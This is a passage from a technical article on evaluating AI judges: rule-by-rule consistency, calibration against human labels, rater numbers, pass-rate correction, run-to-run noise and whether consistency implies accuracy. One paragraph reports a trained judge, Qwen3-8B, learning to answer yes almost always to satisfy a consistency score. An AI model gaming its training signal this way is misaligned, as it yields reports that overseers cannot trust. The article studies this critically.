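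Yu and colleagues measured this more directly by comparing the mark a judge gave each criterion when assessing several together with the mark it gave the same criterion alone. In that experiment, marks were less stable when the list was longer. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average difference for Qwen3-32B rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

### Do the remedies work?

Liao and colleagues tried changing the prompt, training the judge and rewriting the rules. They compared three prompts: a basic one requesting only a verdict on the set of rules, one instructing the judge to consider every rule before answering, and one requiring it to write out a verdict on each rule. The table shows the inconsistency rate for each prompt.

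| Judge | Basic prompt | Told to consider each rule | Made to write each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Writing out every verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent, and made no difference to Gemma. A developer would therefore have to test each judge to find its best prompt. Even the best combination of judge and prompt in the table was inconsistent on 38% of exchanges.

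Training reduced inconsistency more. The team used reinforcement learning to bring Gemma's verdicts on the whole set of rules into line with its verdicts on each rule separately. Gemma judged each exchange eight times, and the training reinforced the verdicts most likely to match the untrained model's most severe verdict on any single rule. A penalty discouraged Gemma from changing its single-rule verdicts instead. On exchanges not used in training, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of Gemma's verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on single rules.

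A judge that always answered yes might have done better. If nearly all the original contradictions were cases where a separate call found a violation and the verdict on the set did not, then at least one rule drew a yes in about 70% of exchanges, and such a judge would be inconsistent on only the other 30%. Gemma continued to use all three answers, but Qwen3-8B, trained with the same method, came to answer yes almost every time. Its inconsistency also fell substantially, which shows that training on a consistency score can reward a judge for giving the same answer regardless of the exchange.

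False alarms on separate rules can also add up in the training target. Liao and colleagues estimated the chance of each separate verdict from only two runs per rule. Suppose a response breaks none of the 57 rules, but for two of them the judge wrongly answers yes in one of the two runs. The method then estimates the chance of at least one violation as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, so it rewards the judge three times as much for answering yes as for answering no.

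The third remedy changes the rules instead of the judge. In RuleForge, one AI agent looks for exchanges on which the rules are ambiguous, and another rewrites the rules to make them clearer. Gemma served as both agents and as a panel of judges, applying 12 strategies of interpretation. The more these judges disagreed about an exchange, the more ambiguous the rules were scored. Liao and colleagues ran RuleForge ten times and tested the two most successful sets of rules on new exchanges. These sets resolved the contradiction in 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges, and introduced a new one in about 4%.

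Both new sets state which rules take priority and add exceptions, such as dropping the warm tone when a user asks for a different one. This makes the library problem less likely, because a judge that sees one rule also sees its exceptions. (The separate calls always include the rules on priority.)

But the two sets rank the rules differently. One puts the safety and legal rules above everything else. The other puts the user's explicit instructions above them, even though they include the ban on sexual content involving minors, which the Model Spec allows no user to override. Both sets passed an automatic check that they preserved the intent of the original, and Liao and colleagues judged both to be valid interpretations of the simplified rules, which have no ranking. They also warn that people should check any rules the system produces. Both sets made Gemma more consistent, so a developer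 can't tell from the improvement which order of priority is right.

### Were the consistent verdicts more accurate?

Liao and colleagues measured only whether the judge's verdicts matched each other, because the Model Spec comes with no agreed verdicts to compare them against. They trained the judge's verdicts on the whole set of rules to match its verdicts on each rule separately, but they consider the opposite direction equally valid. Training the separate verdicts to match the whole-set ones would have made the judge more lenient about single rules, and could have reduced its inconsistency rate just as much.

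Some evidence favours the separate verdicts. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with reference labels on whether a response met a particular requirement of the user's instructions. The score averaged a judge's accuracy on requirements that were met and on those that weren't. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning and checked each requirement in a separate call, it scored 82.2%, compared with 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%.

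The way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark probably exaggerates this advantage. They first had four models check whole lists at once and kept only the requirements on which the models disagreed, so every item had already caused problems for this method. They then took most of their labels from models that judged the requirements one at a time, so the labels are not neutral between the two methods. The labels are still reasonable, since two people who labelled a sample of 160 items agreed with 85% of the models' labels. Many of the requirements, such as a limit on length, also need less interpretation than "Be responsible".

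Yu and colleagues found more mixed results. They had Qwen and Llama models check medical conversations against lists of criteria, and used GPT-4.1's verdicts as the reference. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it judged criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it judged them together (77.3% against 72.9%).

They then trained the models to make their joint assessments match their separate ones. After training, Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict with both methods on 87.4% of criteria, up from 81.9%. But its joint verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on only 73.1%, down from 77.3%. The other three models improved by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Yu and colleagues conclude that greater consistency didn't reduce quality, but for Qwen3-8B it apparently did, if GPT-4.1 is a fair reference.

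## What is a judge calibrated against, and how much of its score is noise?

Whether training made Qwen3-8B a worse judge depends on how good GPT-4.1's verdicts are, which no consistency test can measure. To find out, developers need reference labels from people they trust. They usually call the work that follows "calibration", a term that covers three different tasks.

Developers tune a judge until its verdicts match reference labels and correct its results for known errors. They also measure its noise, which is how much its scores vary when nothing has changed. A difference smaller than that variation may not be real, like a gain of 300 grams on a bathroom scale whose repeated readings vary by half a kilogram.

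### Who sets the standard?

A grading instruction such as "4: robust code with minor flaws" is vague until somebody sees an example. Anchor examples are pieces of work whose grade the raters have already settled, with at least one for each grade. They show human raters what the grades mean, and developers can put them in the judge's prompt too. (A language model can generate examples for each grade, but then the standard is the model's.)

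The most useful anchors are cases that a judge would otherwise get wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It gave a tidy program a 4 for robustness, even though the program kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. A human expert gave the program a 1. That program would make a better anchor for the lowest grade than an obviously messy one.

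The choice of raters determines whose standard the judge learns. Senior engineers can spot a memory leak that most people would miss. There are no such experts on whether a remark is offensive, so D3code, a dataset of offensiveness ratings, uses 4,309 raters from 21 countries.

Raters will disagree, and the right response depends on why. If one engineer overlooked the leak, a discussion will settle the grade, and Wahi's engineers resolved their disagreements by consensus. But if six of ten raters find a comment toxic, perhaps nobody has made a mistake. Recording only "toxic" would make it look the same as a comment that all ten found toxic. It's safer to keep the individual ratings, since anyone can work out the majority later.

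Disagreement between human raters also limits what a high score can mean. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on 200 graded answers to technical questions. The best judge had a kappa of 0.620, compared with 0.562 for the human raters. A judge with an even higher score on those labels might only be better at predicting the raters' quirks.

### How many raters does each item need?

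An average grade is a good reference if a different group of raters would give roughly the same one. Let $\rho_1$ be the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. The expected correlation between the averages of two groups of $k$ people is then

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by AI models, uses this formula to choose the number of raters. Its developers wanted $\rho_k$ to be at least 0.75 and estimated $\rho_1$ from a pilot in which people rated 30 drawings. To be safe, they used the low end of the estimate's range, which required 12 creativity ratings per drawing. The central estimate would have required about seven, so using the low end added about 15,000 ratings across the 3,000 drawings.

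With a fixed budget, more ratings per item mean fewer items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off by simulation. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human ratings so that they could generate as many ratings as they liked. They then simulated two AI models, which could equally be two judges. Model A answers as the human raters would, and model B does the same with added noise, so a reliable test should find that A is better.

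The answer depended on how the test measured "better". Accuracy compares only the most common answers. If six raters in ten call a comment toxic and a judge does so in nine runs out of ten, the most common answers match and the judge gets full marks. Total variation compares the whole spread of answers by adding up the differences between the shares giving each answer. Here it is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6, so the judge loses marks because its answers vary less than the raters' do.

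For each measure, the table shows the smallest budget that was enough to distinguish A from B when B's answers were 30% noise, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that budget.

| Ratings | Accuracy: budget | Raters per item | Total variation: budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
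| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) write that reliable results often require more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. The table shows that more than ten raters are needed mainly for measures like total variation. Developers who only want to know whether a judge matches the majority should usually spend their money on more items rather than more raters per item.

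The large numbers of raters per item are not a general rule, though, because they leave very few items. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. In the simulation, a few items are enough to detect B's noise because its proportion is the same on every item. A real judge might handle most comments well but fail on sarcasm, and eight comments may not include a sarcastic one. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say they could not afford.

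The simulation also gave every item fresh raters. In practice, one person rates many items, and if a strict teacher marks every essay, adding more essays won't average out her strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), accounts for this by resampling real ratings in batches that share the same raters. On the toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to compare two models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Labels from the same three people on every item are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of labels from fresh raters.

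### Why do tuned judges do worse on new items?

Wahi's team revised their code judge's prompt until the judge's grade exactly matched the reference grade for 80% of the 15 code directories they used for tuning. (Another passage in the paper says there were ten.) With the same prompt, the judge's grade matched for only 51.9% of all 54 directories in the benchmark.

The judge matched the labels on 12 of the 15 directories and 28 of the 54. The 54 include the 15, so if the same 12 still matched, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The engineers had graded only the 15, and a model tuned to their grades had labelled the other 39, so part of the drop may come from the change of labeller. The rest of the drop is probably overfitting, meaning the prompt had adapted to the quirks of particular items.

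Overfitting doesn't require anyone to put the answers in the prompt, because picking the best of several prompts is enough. Suppose that ten prompts would each match 52% of grades in the long run. On 15 items, some will be lucky, and the best of the ten will match 71% on average. Nearly one time in four, it will match at least 80%. (This assumes that the prompts' luck is independent. Revisions of a single prompt tend to succeed on the same items, which makes the effect smaller.)

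Developers therefore need test items that play no part in tuning. Anchors in the prompt count as tuning items, and so do close variants of tuning items. For example, if the tuning set contains an essay, a paraphrase of that essay doesn't belong in the test set.

Checking the test score repeatedly also turns test items into tuning items. Wahi's team tried six versions of the prompt on all 54 directories. The first five matched on 42.6% to 46.3% of them and the sixth on 51.9%, so even the 51.9% is the best of six attempts.

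The sixth version made the judge write its reasons before its grade, which Wahi calls the most effective change of the campaign. It matched five more directories than the fifth version. Even if it also matched every directory the fifth had matched, that gain would fall just short of statistical significance. The average error also fell, from 0.72 to 0.57 points. The change may well have helped, but a new set of directories would be a much better test.

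### How can a pass rate be corrected?

Developers can also adjust a judge's results for its errors instead of trying to reduce the errors. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good essays and 30% of bad ones. Given 50 good and 50 bad essays, it will pass 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones. That is a pass rate of 60%, although only 50% of the essays are good.

To work backwards from that figure, let $\theta$ be the true share of good essays, $g$ the share of good essays that the judge passes, and $b$ the share of bad essays that it passes. Its overall pass rate is

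$$p = g\theta + b(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-b}{g-b} = \frac{0.6-0.3}{0.9-0.3} = 0.5$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and used in epidemiology to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using the same two rates as an example. They point out that this judge overstates the true rate when it is below 75% and understates it above that. The judge also understates differences. If the share of good essays rises from 50% to 60%, its pass rate rises only from 60% to 66%.

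The correction adds uncertainty, because developers have to estimate $g$ and $b$ from labelled essays. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the result as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{g(1-g)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_0}}{(g-b)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of essays judged, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad essays with human labels. If the judge marks 1,000 essays, and people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad ones, the corrected estimate is 50% with a margin of about 10 percentage points either way.

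But if people graded 200 essays drawn at random from the batch, without using the judge, the margin of error would be 7 points, so correcting a judge this weak is worse than ignoring it. With a judge that is wrong about only 5% of good essays and 5% of bad ones, the margin after correction is about 5 points. The weaker judge is still useful if developers can reuse the same 200 labels for many batches, but that requires its error rates to stay the same.

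### When does the correction fail?

A judge's error rates can differ between the systems it marks. Suppose 55% of an old system's essays are good, and developers find that the judge passes 90% of its good essays and 30% of its bad ones. Only 50% of a new system's essays are good, but its bad ones are so fluent that the judge passes half of them. The judge therefore passes 63% of the old system's essays and 70% of the new one's. Correcting both figures with the old system's rates gives 55% and 67%, so the new system looks 12 points better when it is really 5 points worse.

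Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two judges marked answers to exam questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference $g - b$, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was similar for both models in maths, at 0.64 and 0.67, but in biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' biology results with the judge's error rates on one model's answers gave a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

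Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. Developers then need labels for every model, so sharing error rates saves much less labelling. A low J also makes the corrected estimate less reliable, because the correction divides by J. If J is 0.1, a one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

The correction is also fragile when the thing being counted is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged which of 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94. With only three mistakes to estimate from, the true rate of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If the judge called 5% of all pairs similar, the corrected share could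 be zero or as high as 4.5%.

No formula can correct for a kind of fault that the judge never detects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI agents carrying out transactions and caught about a fifth of the fault patterns. Multiplying the number of faults it reports by five assumes that it catches a fifth of each kind. If it misses one kind completely, it will report none of that kind, however common they are, and only human checks will reveal them.

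The formula still works when the labelled essays contain a different share of good work from the batch, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of good work among the labelled items while the test set stayed at about 51% good. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by less than 0.007 on average. The paper's own method was off by 0.14 when the labelled items were 30% or 70% good.

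A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $y$ is the share of labelled essays that people passed, and the bracket is the judge's pass rate on the whole batch minus its pass rate on the labelled essays. Suppose people pass 48% of the labelled essays, while the judge passes 58% of those and 60% of the batch. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the estimate is 48% + 2% = 50%. The method chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance, so a useless judge gets a $\lambda$ near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, it performed much better than the Rogan-Gladen estimate when the judge was weak. But it needs labels for every system, and the labelled essays must resemble the batch.

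### How much do scores move when nothing has changed?

Even a well-tuned judge with known error rates gives somewhat different results on each run. Yagubyan used the 50 comparisons per question to estimate how many runs give a stable verdict. A single run matched the majority verdict of the 50 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the questions, 90% took 15 runs and 95% took more than 50.

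Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation but didn't remove it. The share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to tiny differences in how the provider's computers process each request. But if the answers still changed places between runs, some of it may be position bias. One question still split evenly at temperature 0, and a judge that always picks the first answer would produce that split without any randomness.

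In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave judges identical input ten times at temperature 0, which rules out this explanation. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 questions, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the judges ran on Google's cloud platform, so some of the difference may come from the servers rather than the models. The difference is still too large for developers to use one judge's noise figure for another.

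Changes in individual verdicts partly cancel out in a benchmark's total, because some favour one model and some the other. Yagubyan calculates that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes per run, enough to put in doubt the ranking of models up to ten points apart. But if each verdict has a 13.6% chance of going against the majority, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the total is only 3.4 points.

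Ayyagari's results show the same cancellation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models filled the top places in all ten runs, but with the Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Yet even for Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbours on each leaderboard were too small to be statistically significant. Ayyagari traces this mainly to the limited number of questions, because a different 500 questions would have given somewhat different scores. Repeating the same questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If a model wins half of 500 comparisons, and each verdict has a 5% chance of differing from the judge's usual one, a single run has a standard error of 2.24 points. Averaging ten runs lowers it only to 2.04, while running 1,000 questions once lowers it to 1.58 with a fifth as many judge calls.

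Repeated runs also can't correct mistakes that a judge makes consistently. Yagubyan's 95% measures agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. One vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5%, and a majority of five 48.2%. The votes mostly repeated the same errors. More runs make sense when a single verdict matters, as in a decision about one person, but adding questions improves a ranking more than adding runs does.

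### What happens when the judge is replaced?

Providers update their models often, and an updated judge can change a system's score even if the system stays the same. Suppose an update to the essay judge raises the share of good essays it passes from 90% to 95% and lowers the share of bad essays it passes from 30% to 10%. If half of a system's essays are good, its pass rate falls from 60% to 52.5%, even though its essays are no worse. Correcting each pass rate with the error rates of the judge version that produced it gives 50%, the true share of good essays, both times.

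Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges. Only two of the 18 tests between neighbouring versions showed a significant change in accuracy, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive MiniMax releases. The latest, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places.

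However, two judges that each get 85% of comparisons right can still disagree on up to 30% of them if they make their mistakes on different items. A developer could therefore see no significant change in accuracy and still get a different ranking. In Ayyagari's study, 12 of 15 expected results between pairs of models held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only 8 held with every judge that tested them.

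Before switching judge versions, developers should run the old and new versions on the same calibration suite and count the changed verdicts as well as the errors. If they wait, the old version may no longer be available. Ayyagari had planned to compare two Gemini Pro versions, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

### How uncertain is a single grade?

A prediction set replaces a judge's single grade with a range that should contain the human grade, say, 90% of the time. This helps in assessing whether one particular essay deserved its 3, for which a pass rate with a margin of error is of little use. Gupta and Kumar built such sets for their judges' marks on news summaries, which ran from 1 to 5.

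The method starts with summaries that people have already marked, and records how far the judge's mark was from the rounded average of the human marks. With 99 summaries and a target of 90%, it sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold, $\hat q$. For a new summary with mark $\hat y$, the set contains every grade within that distance:

$$C = \{\,y : |\hat y - y| \le \hat q\,\}$$

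If the threshold is 1, a mark of 3 becomes "2 to 4" and a mark of 5 becomes "4 or 5". As long as the new summaries resemble the old ones, at least 90% of the sets will contain the human grade on average across all summaries. The sets could still miss the human grade much more often on a particular kind of summary, such as very short ones.

Gupta and Kumar found that the sets contained about 3.0 of the five grades for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and consistency. A set of 4.9 grades out of five gives almost no information about the human grade. However, even a consistent judge can produce wide sets. If a judge always marks two points lower than people do, the threshold is 2, and its mark of 3 becomes "1 to 5", even though people always give a 5 in that case. Adding two points to every mark before setting the threshold would shrink that set to a single grade.

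Gupta and Kumar also propose using the width of a set to tell how reliable the judge is on that summary. They report that wider sets went with larger errors (a correlation of 0.576) and that different judges tended to have wide sets for the same summaries, which they attribute to the difficulty of the summary. But by their formula, all summaries with the same threshold and mark have sets of the same width. Marks in the middle of the scale get wider sets only because there are grades on both sides. Judges could therefore agree on the widths because they give middle marks to the same summaries. Combining results from different judges and criteria could also produce much of the correlation with error, since judges and criteria with larger errors have higher thresholds, and so wider sets.

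The width of the set can flag difficult summaries only if it depends on something about the summary itself. One option is to have the judge mark each summary several times and widen the set where its marks vary. This would catch summaries that the judge marks inconsistently, but not those to which it gives the same wrong mark every time.

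## Can a judge be consistent and still wrong?

A judge can be perfectly consistent without reading the answers. The table shows how three trivial judges, which follow fixed rules that ignore quality, do on the main kinds of test. One declares every comparison a tie, one picks the longer answer, and one picks whichever answer comes first.

| Test | Always a tie | The longer answer wins | The first answer wins |
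|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same input | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Swapping the answers (IPI on Sage) | 0, perfect | 0, perfect | 1, the worst score |
| Transitivity (TOV on Sage) | 0, perfect | 0, perfect | 15 |
| Adding an error that should change the winner | Never changes its verdict | Changes it only if the edit changes which answer is longer | Never changes its verdict |

The perfect scores follow from Sage's definitions. Let $L_i$ be the length of answer $i$. The second judge's verdict depends only on the sign of $L_i - L_j$, which reverses when the answers swap places. So $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$ for every pair, and IPI is 0. Ranking the six answers by length also reproduces all 30 verdicts, so no verdict has to change and TOV is 0.

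The same argument works for any judge that scores each answer independently and picks the one with the higher score. The score could measure the answer's quality or count its commas. A judge that always declares a tie is one that gives every answer the same score. A judge that always picks the worse answer also achieves perfect consistency.

Conversely, if a judge scores 0 on both measures, its verdicts must match some ranking of the six answers, with ties allowed. There are 4,683 such rankings, so for each question 4,683 different sets of verdicts get a perfect score, and at most one of them is right.

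Nobody would deploy these trivial judges, but real ones can sometimes behave like them. A judge that falls back on length whenever it is unsure will flip less often than one that tries to weigh nearly equal answers on their merits, so it will score higher on Sage. Padding one answer with empty sentences would expose this reliance on length. A benchmark's developers can also run the trivial judges and publish their scores next to those of real judges, so that readers know how much a good score rules out.

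### Which kind of consistency goes with good judgement?

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published a test in which 21 judges from nine providers made about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human votes. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness, in subjects such as maths and coding. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The team set the temperature to 0 and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length before answering.

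Two judges repeated themselves almost perfectly and still had a strong position bias. Norman and colleagues measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two runs and equals 1 when every run agrees. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. Their position bias, the distance between the first answer's share of wins and 50%, was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini. High repeatability and strong bias are compatible, although Norman and colleagues call the combination the consistency-bias paradox. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 1 for repeatability and 0.5, the maximum, for bias.

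The bias figures are hard to reconcile with the flip rates in the same study. When a judge prefers the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win, so those pairs can't move the first position's share of wins away from 50%. If Qwen had to pick a winner every time, its bias would be at most half its flip rate, even if every flip favoured the same position. It flipped on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, so the limit would be 0.095. Ties may explain the rest of the reported bias. If a tie counts as a comparison the first answer didn't win, a judge that declares many ties will look biased against the first position even if the order has no effect on it.

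The flip rates are safer evidence for the same conclusion. Qwen had the highest repeatability on JudgeBench but flipped on 36.7% of the pairs. GPT-4o mini, which wasn't one of the two "paradoxical" judges, had a repeatability of 0.959 on MT-Bench but flipped on 12.7% of the pairs there and 38.0% of those on JudgeBench.

The study also includes enough data to see how these two kinds of consistency relate to agreement with the reference labels. The table shows rank correlations calculated from the published figures for the 17 judges that have all three measures.

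| Kind of consistency | Correlation with kappa, MT-Bench | Correlation with kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when repeated | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Same verdict when the answers swap places | 0.83 | 0.89 |

On MT-Bench, how often a judge flips is a good predictor of how well it agrees with people, while its repeatability doesn't predict this at all. That makes sense at temperature 0, where most judges repeat themselves most of the time and the differences between them probably have more to do with hardware and close calls than with judgement.

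Part of the correlation for flips is arithmetic. If one of two answers is correct, a judge that changes its verdict when they swap places must be wrong at least once. GPT-4o mini's flips on JudgeBench therefore guarantee that at least 19% of its verdicts across both orders were wrong. The table doesn't show that judges that flip less are any better on the verdicts that stay the same after the swap.

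### Why do judges change places between benchmarks?

A judge that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. (The abstract gives the largest change as 14 places, but Llama's ranks are 15 apart in the results.) Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

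Norman and colleagues conclude that rankings don't transfer between benchmarks, but most of the disagreement involves MT-Bench. The JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings have a correlation of 0.89, calculated from the published ranks. MT-Bench's ranking has a correlation of only about 0.5 with each.

One reason is that the judges' scores on MT-Bench are close together. Kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 there, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. With 2,391 comparisons, each kappa on MT-Bench has a margin of error of roughly 0.03. The judges ranked 2nd to 15th are all within that distance of Llama's 0.465, so its 5th place was partly luck.

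Llama placed 20th on JudgeBench with a kappa of 0.283, and even with a margin of error of about 0.10 it belongs near the bottom. A judge scores well on MT-Bench by predicting which answer people will like, but on JudgeBench it has to work out which answer is right. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, had nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench kappa nearly doubled, from 0.309 to 0.606. A developer choosing between them to judge maths homework would learn almost nothing from their MT-Bench scores.

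### Is raw agreement really that misleading?

Norman and colleagues' first finding is that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges do. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511.

Chance agreement alone can't produce a gap that large. With two possible outcomes and 50% agreement by chance, raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.70. For kappa to be 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 69%. That would require Gemini and the human voters each to pick the answer in the same position, such as the first, about 81% of the time, which is implausible for MT-Bench.

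The likely explanation is that the two numbers cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues define raw agreement so that it leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. But when they discuss kappa, they describe MT-Bench as having three outcomes (first answer, second answer or tie) and chance agreement of about one third, which implies that kappa includes the ties. On that assumption, one can work backwards from the kappa to the raw agreement on all comparisons:

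$$p_o = 0.511 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67$$

Gemini probably agreed with people on about 67% of all comparisons. Including ties lowers its agreement from 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance lowers it further to 51%. Slightly more than half of the gap between 85% and 51% therefore comes from the ties rather than the correction for chance.

RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, fits this explanation. Gemini's raw agreement of 95.6% should give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. JudgeBench fits less well, since raw agreement of 96.4% should give 0.93 and the reported value is 0.841. Perhaps Gemini declared some ties there that were included in the kappa but not in the raw agreement.

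Norman and colleagues offer a different explanation for the size of the gap on MT-Bench, which is that its balanced labels raise chance agreement. But three equally common outcomes make chance agreement lower than two do. If both numbers covered the same comparisons, the gap would be

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e\,(1 - p_o)}{1 - p_e}$$

For a judge with 84.9% agreement, that is about 8 points with three outcomes and 15 with two. Developers should still report kappa, as Norman and colleagues recommend, but alongside the raw agreement for the same comparisons.

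Gemini's numbers are also almost identical to those GPT-4 got on the same benchmark in 2023. Judges have surely improved since then, but GPT-4 already agreed with the human experts about as often as they agreed with each other, so a better judge probably has little room to score higher against the MT-Bench votes.

### Can consistency stand in for accuracy?

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that a judge can be consistent and still wrong, and supports this with some data. Its mathematical argument is that a judge's TOV is the smallest number of mistakes it can have made, because correct verdicts never contradict each other.

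This argument can show that an incoherent judge is bad, but not that a coherent one is good. A judge with a TOV of 0 may have made no mistakes or 30. If length had nothing to do with quality, the judge that picks the longer answer would get about 15 of its 30 verdicts wrong. Sage would still rank it above Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average TOV on the hard set is about 4. The argument also works only if a true ranking exists, and answers that beat each other in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, don't have one.

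So the case for using consistency as a proxy for accuracy depends on the data. Sage's developers compared 13 models' IPI and TOV scores with their error rates on two labelled benchmarks. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where one answer is correct and the other is written to look better than it is, the correlations with error rate were 0.80 for IPI and 0.79 for TOV. On 599 questions from RewardBench 2, they were 0.89 and 0.88.

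The LLMBar result is the more convincing of the two. Judges that rely on superficial features do badly on those items, so the more consistent models can't simply have been the ones that most reliably preferred longer or more polished answers. The 599 questions, by contrast, are also part of Sage, and a model that has trouble with a question will tend to be both inconsistent and wrong on it. Both results come from only thirteen models, and with a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.94.

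Sage's scores also correlated, at 0.64 and 0.60, with the width of the confidence intervals that judges produced on Arena-Hard, where narrower intervals mean steadier ratings. This can help when choosing a judge for a leaderboard, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because steady ratings can still be wrong.

### Could general ability explain the correlation?

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, the children with bigger feet read better, so foot size would help someone guess which of two children is the better reader. But the correlation comes from age, and it would mostly disappear among children of the same age.

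Model size may play the same role as age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed a large collection of benchmark results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. He argues that size predicts performance so strongly that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract separate abilities from the scores, they often get a stand-in for size. If so, almost any two difficult tests will correlate across models as different as those on Sage, which range from Qwen3-4B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

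A partial correlation estimates how much of the link between two things would remain among models of equal general ability. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between consistency and accuracy, and $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are their correlations with general ability, it is

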